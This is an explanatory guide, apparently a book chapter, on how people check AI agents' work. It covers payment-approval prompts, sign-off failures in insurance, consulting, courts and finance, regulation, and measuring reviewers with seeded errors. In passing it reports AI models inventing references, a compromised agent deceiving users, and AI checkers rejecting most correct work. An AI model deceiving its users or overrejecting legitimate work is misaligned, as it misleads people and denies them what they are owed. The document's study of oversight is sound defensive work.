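| Invoice | Total: $48,200. No discount deducted. (Opens at the total.) |
| Contract | "A discount of 5% applies to every order." (Opens at the clause.) |
| Consequence | This payment would settle the invoice in full, without a discount. |
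| Not opened | Delivery note |
| Options | Pay $48,200, return for correction, or hold and ask procurement |

A reviewer can read this in under 30 seconds. The mistake is now visible because the contract clause and the missing discount are in adjacent rows. As in the experiment, the consequence line describes the effect without giving a verdict.

This prompt is for contracts where software can find the relevant clause but can't apply it reliably, for example because the discount depends on whether the goods arrived on time. If the agent hasn't opened the contract, the software should make it do so before asking anyone for approval. If the company has no contract with the supplier, the prompt should show that.

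The prompt should take the amount, account and list of opened documents from the payment system and its logs, because the agent may report them incorrectly. The approval should apply only to the payment on the screen, so if the amount or account changes afterwards, the reviewer has to decide again.

"Deny" is too vague for a payment prompt. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. A reviewer who returns this payment for correction should also be able to tell the agent to open the contract before it proposes any payment to a supplier. Otherwise, the agent will make the same mistake on the next invoice. The strong prompt has no "Always allow" button, because changing the standing rules deserves more thought than approving one payment in a queue.

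Nobody has tested this exact prompt, and a summary like this can mislead people when it is wrong. If the software retrieves last year's contract, the prompt will look just as thorough, and the reviewer may approve an overpayment with more confidence than before. Showing the contract's dates beside the clause would give the reviewer a chance to notice the mistake. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose making some summaries deliberately wrong in an experiment to see whether reviewers catch them.

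## Set up sign-off in finance and other regulated work

Most participants in the prompt experiments lost nothing if they approved a bad request. A finance reviewer, lawyer or insurance doctor knows the subject and has a duty to check, and a regulator or court may hold them to it. Their approval is often a sign-off, in which a named person takes responsibility for a decision. These professionals sometimes check more carefully, as seems reasonable to expect, but in several well-documented failures, professionals signed work that nobody had properly read.

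### Few experiments test finance professionals with agents

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that gave finance professionals an agent's source links or approval prompts and counted the errors they caught. JPMorganChase's test of AI investment reports, for example, measured whether sources supported the claims but didn't test whether analysts noticed unsupported ones.

Companies are going ahead without this evidence. When Anthropic launched a product for financial analysts in July 2025, it advertised direct links to source material as a way to verify claims instantly. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists the agents that US brokerage firms are starting to explore, including some that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees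 these firms.

The closest evidence comes from simpler tasks. Brokerage firms mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues tested how well people check this kind of extraction. People who saw the relevant passages judged the AI's answers about as accurately as people who had the full source, and were faster. People who saw an AI-written explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. The study wasn't about finance, but checking a figure from an annual report is much the same task, so it makes sense to show the reviewer the relevant passage rather than an explanation.

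An experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* includes in its review, resembled the supplier payment more closely. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some of the firm's consultants a business problem in which the spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the right answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short training session on using it. Today's models would probably handle the notes better. But the consultants had both documents and were capable of solving the problem, and many still accepted an answer that one of the documents contradicted.

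Auditors can make the opposite mistake and give an AI's evidence too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors received evidence that a client's management had got a complex estimate wrong. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. People might respond the same way when an accounts agent correctly warns of a missing discount.

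The percentages from the earlier experiments don't carry over to a finance department, because the tasks, stakes and error rates differ. But some of the reasons checking failed still apply. Even an expert can't learn about a discount from an invoice that doesn't mention it, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up right answers with the sources in front of them.

### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

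The largest experiment with relevant professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 people in Germany and Italy. About half worked in banking and half in human resources.

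The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

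The researchers assigned the professionals to one of three conditions. One group of 460 chose without AI. Another 474 got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them more sceptical. They didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

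The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

A small push in the same direction across thousands of decisions was enough to reverse the bias, even though these people departed from the AI's advice so often that a manager might conclude they were exercising independent judgement. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can't detect this kind of discrimination, because it is a pattern across many applications. A bank that uses an agent in lending has to compare approval rates between groups of applicants, however carefully its staff review each file.

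EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for reviewers who have no guidance on when to override the AI and no feedback on their decisions. It did not test whether guidance and feedback would help, although participants asked for both in follow-up interviews. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. The stakes were small, with average earnings of about €4 to €6, and participants had no sources to open.

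### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A well-known failure of professional sign-off involved claims software, not an AI agent. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes how software at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match the diagnosis on Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system speeds up payment for routine care.

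At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent one minute on each, they would have needed 5,000 hours, or about 16 doctors working full time for the two months. An auditor could have found this out without opening a medical file, by comparing the number of decisions with the hours the company had staffed.

A doctor can't learn anything about a patient in 1.2 seconds, so the signature added almost nothing to the software's decision. If the list was unsuitable for a particular patient, the doctor had no chance to notice. The speed doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because the software may have matched claims to the list correctly.

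### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report, according to the Associated Press. The report, on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quote from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a law professor with a book outside her field. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model.

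The book's title alone made a reader with the right background suspicious. Anyone at Deloitte or the government department could have found the same error by looking up the book. Both organizations had professional reasons to check, but each may have assumed that somebody else had done so.

The department said that the corrections didn't affect the report's substance or recommendations. If so, the argument didn't depend on the invented references, which may be why nobody noticed that the sources didn't exist. A reviewer with limited time should start with the sources that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. False references are still a warning sign, because they show that claims got into the report without anyone comparing them with a source.

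### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the longest public record of sign-off failures with AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

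These totals don't give a failure rate for lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, or how many invented cases the courts missed. Charlotin thinks the number is small, all things considered.

The quarterly counts are falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the counts are falling mainly because drafts contain fewer invented cases, rather than because lawyers catch more of them. Better tools can also leave behind the more difficult errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that specialised legal research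 tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before they answer.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed quotations to them that don't appear in the cases. After learning of the error, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 people, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

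This is only one case, but it shows that a policy and training don't guarantee careful checking. The lawyer corrected the fault that somebody had pointed out, but he needed to open the decisions and compare them with his argument. A payment reviewer could make a similar mistake by correcting a misspelt supplier name but approving the wrong amount.

### When professionals dismiss good warnings

Hospitals have the opposite problem. Prescribing software may warn a doctor of an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, and the doctor can override the warning. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

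A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, analysed 157,483 alerts and had experts judge whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. Two kinds of alert make the point best:

| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
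| Patient is allergic to the drug | 77% | 92% |
| Dose may be unsafe for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the allergy alerts and the kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two alerts alike. Hospitals should remove many of the allergy alerts, which often rely on outdated or trivial entries in the patient's record, and find out why doctors ignore the kidney alerts.

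The same reasoning applies to warnings from a payment agent. If a "contract not opened" notice appears on 300 payments a month and matters for three of them, reviewers will learn to dismiss it, and they will be right 99% of the time. The team should narrow the notice to payments where a contract exists and could change the amount. Telling reviewers to take every notice seriously would take a lot of their time, and they probably wouldn't keep it up.

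### Does accountability make people check?

Many companies assume that people will check a result they have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's earlier experiments. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for other things, such as fast responses, did not reduce these errors.

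A company that tracks only how many payments its reviewers clear each week mainly holds them accountable for speed, even if it says they are responsible for accuracy.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that telling airline pilots they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. Telling pilots they were accountable may have added little because they already know they answer for the aircraft, and the same could be true of finance reviewers with a professional licence.

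A public scandal may work as a stronger reminder. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, ran experiments on how people respond to an algorithm's predictions. In one experiment, Dutch citizens followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, held shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of bias, but they couldn't test this because they had no similar group from before the scandal.

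### What checking costs the reviewer

Reviewers who are responsible for errors also need time to check for them. Suppose a company expects its reviewers to handle 30 payments an hour, or one every two minutes. Comparing an invoice with its contract takes five minutes, and returning a payment takes another 20 minutes of emails to procurement and the supplier. A reviewer who catches the missing discount saves the company $2,410 but uses the time allowed for about 12 payments, and so looks less productive than one who approves the wrong amount in ten seconds.

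In this company, reviewers who find an error fall behind. Better links would shorten the five minutes but not the 20. The company could save more of the reviewer's time by adding a button that sends the payment to procurement with the invoice and contract clause attached. It should also count a returned payment as finished work, so that reviewers don't lose out by returning one.

In other cases, disagreeing with the software can take much more work than agreeing. At Cigna, a doctor could deny a batch of claims with a few clicks, but would have had to open a patient's file to find a reason to disagree with the software. Reviewers will tend to choose whichever decision takes less work, so a team should time both.

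Penalizing individuals for mistakes has limits. The lawyer in Brinsa's account could have opened the cited decisions, so holding him responsible is fair. But a payment reviewer who sees only the invoice can't find the discount. Fining that reviewer would not prevent the next overpayment, and it might make reviewers delay correct payments to protect themselves. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. The person who decided what the payment screen shows should be held responsible when it omits information the reviewer needs.

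### What the rules ask of the reviewer

While the EU AI Act was still a draft, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that the law should require evidence that human review works, rather than just a person's presence. It cited the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, when a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg. The operator had been supervising the car for nearly 20 minutes and by then had no time to act.

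Article 14 of the final Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

But Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an effective overseer should catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since explaining the bias to Skitka's participants only partly helped.

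The requirement doesn't apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include recruitment and judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not paying suppliers. A bank's lending agent will therefore probably have to meet Article 14, while the accounts agent in the running example probably won't.

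US banking regulators have said less about agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But it says generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It therefore does not yet tell banks how their reviewers should check an agent's work. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under the general expectations that apply to everything they do. The regulators also planned to ask for information on how banks use them.

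FINRA is more specific, though its advice creates no new legal requirements. In its 2026 report, it lists agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk, and says firms "may wish to consider" where to put a human in the loop. It also mentions regular checks of AI output for errors or bias, but none of these measures tests whether the human reviewer catches mistakes.

The report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, goes further in limiting what agents can do. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says the suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A brokerage that followed this advice could let an agent prepare the $48,200 payment but not send it. This protects the firm from an agent that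 pays without asking, but not from the missing discount, because a person would still send the wrong amount.

Ruppert's list of agents included some that execute trades, so some firms are exploring the kind of access that FINRA now advises against. Those firms will need stronger evidence that their reviewers check the agents' work than firms whose agents only write drafts.

Singapore's rules cover agents explicitly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026, and their oversight requirements take effect a year later. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes an industry framework, developed alongside the guidelines, that sets out how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when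 it brings in a person, and what it records at every decision. Unlike a plain log of approvals, these records would let an auditor see what the reviewer had on the screen.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks about human review | Does it ask for evidence that the review works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | In part. Oversight must be effective, but nobody has to measure how many errors people catch |
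| US bank guidance on model risk | Nothing specific, because it excludes agents | No |
| FINRA's oversight reports | Consider where to put a person, keep logs, limit access | No, though it suggests regular checks of the AI's output |
| IMDA's framework for agents | Set approval checkpoints and audit the overseers regularly | Yes |

IMDA's framework comes closest to addressing whether people really check an agent's work, but it isn't specific to finance. An audit of overseers could also be a formality if it only confirms that they completed their training.

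Another approach is to specify what the signer must check. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires anyone submitting a filing to verify that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited". The rule still relies on a signature, but the signature covers a specific claim that the other side can test in minutes. A rule like this could also apply to a lawyer who removes the quotation marks but keeps an inaccurate account of the cases.

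Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few US financial advisory firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI, although they use it more than ever. Firms that write one should aim to do more than satisfy the current rules, because a company could meet every US expectation described here and still approve the $48,200 payment.

### A sign-off for supplier payments

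Here is how a finance department could apply this evidence. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, but each part addresses a failure described above.

| Part of the sign-off | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | "Approved" | "The contract price is $45,790 under clause 7" |
| Time | 30 payments an hour, whatever they are | Five minutes for each high-risk payment |
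| Returning a payment | The reviewer writes to procurement and falls behind | One click, and it counts as finished work |
| Responsibility | The reviewer answers for every loss | The reviewer answers for the listed comparisons, and a named manager for what the screen shows |
| Feedback | None | The reviewer hears when a supplier statement or audit reveals an error |

The first row matters most because "approved" could mean the reviewer checked the contract, glanced at the invoice or trusted the agent. A reviewer who must enter the contract price and the clause has to open the contract. The software must leave these boxes empty, because if the agent fills them in, the reviewer can just click to confirm. Filling them in takes time, so the department should require it only for large or unusual payments and a small random sample of the rest.

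The manager then has to give reviewers enough time. Suppose the department handles 1,000 payments a month, of which 100 are high-risk. At five minutes each, the high-risk payments take 8.3 hours. Approving the other 900 in batches, at an average of ten seconds each, takes another 2.5 hours. The total is about 11 hours a month, compared with 83 hours if every payment got the full check. If the log shows that reviewers cleared all 100 high-risk payments in an hour, they can't have made the comparisons they signed for. The manager should find out whether they had enough time before blaming them.

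Finance departments often ask a second person to approve large payments. This can work well if the two people check independently: if each misses 30% of errors, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But in Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, and a second approver who sees the first one's signature may assume the payment has already been checked. If the second person misses 80% of the errors the first missed, the pair misses 24% of all errors, compared with 30% for one person, which is a small improvement for twice the work.

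The EU AI Act addresses part of this problem. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. A finance department can keep its checks separate by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second. It can also have one reviewer work out the amount from the contract, without seeing the agent's proposal, while the other compares the account number with the bank details on file. The reviewer working from the contract would have a good chance of noticing that the company owes $45,790.

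## Measure whether people really verified

A reviewer who signs for the contract price may still miss an error elsewhere in the payment, so a team also has to test the review itself. The most direct way is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among realistic payments and count how many of the faulty payments the reviewers stop. A study of programmers shows why confidence ratings and activity logs can't replace that count.

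### Feeling careful, looking careful and catching the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, was broken and visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions said the tests covered only basic functions.

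In one task, the program had to total each member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this bug, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is people's own rating of how carefully and successfully they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they did to check, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. For a payment, these correspond roughly to how confident the reviewer is, what they do to check the payment, and whether they verify it.

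The study produced 71 usable attempts at tasks with a hidden defect. This table shows how many reached each stage, with the equivalent for the $48,200 payment that should have been $45,790:

| Stage | Attempts | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 (92%) | The reviewer opens the invoice or asks the agent if it is sure |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 (56%) | The reviewer looks for the agreed price |
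| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 (49%) | The discount clause and the undiscounted total are both on screen |
| Recognised the defect | 30 (42%) | The reviewer realises that $48,200 is too much |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 28 (39%) | The reviewer stops or corrects the payment |

A log that recorded only whether people did any extra checking would have reported 92%, when they resolved 39% of the defects.

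The paper also breaks down the 43 failed attempts. In six, people ran only the required tests. In 23, they made generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code. In five, they investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five they produced evidence that revealed the defect but misread it. In the last four, they recognised the defect but didn't fix it.

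So more than half of the failures came from people who did check, but in a way that was unlikely to expose the problem. Telling them to check more would probably have produced more generic checks. Similarly, opening the invoice a second time is unlikely to help a payment reviewer who doesn't know that the contract sets the price.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People resolved the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 caught a scheduling defect that merged back-to-back classes. Skill also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so a company's most frequent users may not be its best reviewers.

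### What ratings and sensors could show

People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Halfway through, the researchers showed everyone which of their first three programs had worked. People then resolved 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, but their confidence ratings were no better a guide to whether they had succeeded. The improvement could have come from the feedback or from practice, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

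People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who rated themselves low. A manager could ask a reviewer which payments got less attention than usual, but shouldn't rank reviewers by how thorough they say they are.

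Time was the clearest signal in the logs. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that gap is probably time spent fixing the code, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have led people to the defect.

People also spent more of the task without typing when they resolved the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, but a log would look the same if they were checking a phone. Typing speed and the distance people moved the cursor did not differ between successes and failures.

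Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. In the pooled data, people who resolved the defect moved their eyes between points less often. But among the 16 people who had one success and one failure, the pattern reversed for the rate of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on a point). The heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish successes from failures, or even tasks with a defect from tasks without one. These measures were averaged over whole tasks, so they could have missed brief changes, but the study gives a finance department no reason to buy such sensors.

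*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that time was only weakly related to catching errors in a different programming task. Fifty-five programming students used an AI tool that suggested one line of code at a time and sometimes made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as counting down when the program needed to count up. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones (a correlation of −0.26). Those who accepted more suggestions with a single key press accepted many more wrong ones (0.73). The second correlation is partly automatic, because somebody who accepts everything also accepts the errors. Counting single-key acceptances can help identify reviewers whose work needs a closer look, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss.

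### Alertness after a visible failure

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, and one success may have been enough to end that effect.

This finding is tentative because the 11 attempts came from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. People resolved about 40% of hidden defects both before and after they first saw a visible failure, so there was no lasting improvement.

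If a company tells a reviewer about a missed seeded error and puts another one in the next payment, the test may measure a temporary rise in alertness. The company should space seeded errors at random and log how many payments the reviewer has handled since last hearing about a mistake.

### Choose errors that matter

A team should begin with the mistakes it has already made. Refunds, supplier complaints and audits show which ones have cost money, and rechecking recently approved payments can find others. The team can exclude from the measurement any mistake that software could block reliably.

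A single catch rate can mislead if the mix of seeded errors differs from the mix of real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of misread totals but only 20% of missing discounts. If half the seeded errors are of each kind, the overall catch rate is 50%. But if 80% of the real errors are missing discounts and the rest are misread totals, reviewers catch only 32% of real errors (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%). The team should report the rate for each kind and weight the total by how often each kind occurs among real errors.

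For every seeded error, somebody should write down in advance what is wrong, which document shows it, and what the reviewer should do. The reviewer must have access to that document.

Each seeded error also needs a correct payment that resembles it. If every test payment to a supplier with a discount is wrong, reviewers can score well by rejecting anything that mentions a discount. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem in tests of their monitoring software by pairing each attack with a harmless version of the same task.

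Some tests should cover deliberate deception as well as ordinary mistakes. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when a compromised agent deceived them.

### Score catches and false rejections together

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a catch rate can be misleading by itself. Five AI models, not people, reviewed restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. Together, the models caught at least 99% of the errors. But one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a longer account of the work. A company that uses a second AI model to check its accounts agent should therefore test that model with correct payments too.

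Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people tell bad items from good ones from how ready they are to reject anything. The measure of the first is called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of bad items rejected) − z(share of good items rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A spreadsheet can calculate it with NORM.S.INV. A reviewer who rejects correct and wrong payments equally often, like the random reviewer in the approval-rate example, has a d′ of zero. The careful reviewer in that example had the same approval rate but rejected 90% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.93.

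In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, people with the plain prompt rejected 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of safe ones:

d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.13 − (−1.38) ≈ 1.26

With the statement of linked consequences, they rejected 75.8% and 14.2%:

d′ = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.70 − (−1.07) ≈ 1.77

The higher d′ suggests that the statement helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and didn't just make them more suspicious. If d′ had been 1.26, people would have had to reject about 29% of safe requests to catch 75.8% of the unsafe ones, twice as many as they did reject. But with 120 safe and 120 unsafe decisions for each prompt, the margin of error on the difference in d′ is slightly larger than the difference itself. The evidence that people approved fewer unsafe requests is therefore stronger than the evidence that they got better at telling them from safe ones.

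Readiness to reject is called the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(share of bad items rejected) + z(share of good items rejected)]

A high value means that people need a lot of evidence before they reject anything. The value was 0.75 with the plain prompt and 0.19 with the linked statement, so people were also more willing to reject when they saw the linked statement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy or agreement with the AI can hide such a shift.

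How ready should reviewers be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. With each cost measured against making the right decision, it becomes

threshold = (share of good items ÷ share of bad items) × (cost of rejecting a good item ÷ cost of approving a bad one)

The reviewer should divide how likely the evidence is if the payment is wrong by how likely it is if the payment is correct, and reject the payment when the result exceeds a threshold. If 2% of payments are wrong, an error costs $500 and a needless delay costs $10, the threshold is (98 ÷ 2) × (10 ÷ 500) = 0.98, so the reviewer should reject the payment if the evidence points even slightly towards an error. If an error costs only $4, as with the discount on an $80 invoice, the threshold is about 120, so only evidence close to proof justifies the delay.

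When a reviewer catches all or none of the seeded errors, z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%.

A rejection should count as a full catch only if the reviewer identifies the real problem, which Chen and colleagues call a "right-reason hit". A reviewer who returns the $48,200 payment because the supplier's address looks odd has stopped it without noticing the missing discount. Reviewers should give the reason in their own words, because a menu that listed "missing discount" would tell them what to look for.

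### How many seeded errors a test needs

The number of seeded errors needed to estimate a catch rate is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected catch rate and m is the margin of error, with 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 92.2, so the test needs 93 seeded errors. Halving the margin takes about four times as many:

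| Seeded errors | Margin around a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 93 | ±10 points |
| 369 | ±5 points |

If ten reviewers share 93 seeded errors, each gets about nine. The full set is enough to judge the department, but nine errors are too few to rank the reviewers, because someone who catches four and someone who catches seven may be equally good. Survey researchers have a similar problem with attention checks, which are questions that test whether people are reading the instructions. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) examines a survey with four such checks and finds that passing one was only modestly correlated with passing another. Missing a single seeded error would likewise be poor grounds for sending a reviewer a warning letter.

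The calculation also assumes that the team wants to know about only these ten reviewers. A vendor that wants to make claims about reviewers in general needs to test more people, not just use more errors per person, because results for the same person tend to be similar.

Comparing two designs requires a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, a team needs about 150 seeded errors per design. A pilot with 20 would probably miss that improvement.

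The share of correct payments that reviewers reject takes less work to measure. The team only has to recheck the rejected payments, count how many were correct, and divide that count by the number of correct payments, which is close to the total number of payments.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established it, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

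*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts in reluctance, so the average shift may be overestimated, but its direction was very consistent.

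A shift like this can make reviewers miss many more unsafe requests. If reviewers with the linked-consequence prompt kept their d′ of 1.77 but became as reluctant to reject as people with the plain prompt, they would catch 55% of unsafe requests instead of 76%, even though they could tell safe requests from unsafe ones just as well. Half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, so a department where 2% of payments are wrong should expect a lower catch rate than the experiment found.

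Nobody seems to have measured this effect for agents' payments. Checking a payment against a contract differs from looking for a gun in an X-ray image, but reviewers in both jobs find nothing most of the time.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. A payment screen that shows "Correct" after each approval could have the same effect. Telling reviewers only about errors they missed and good payments they rejected would be safer.

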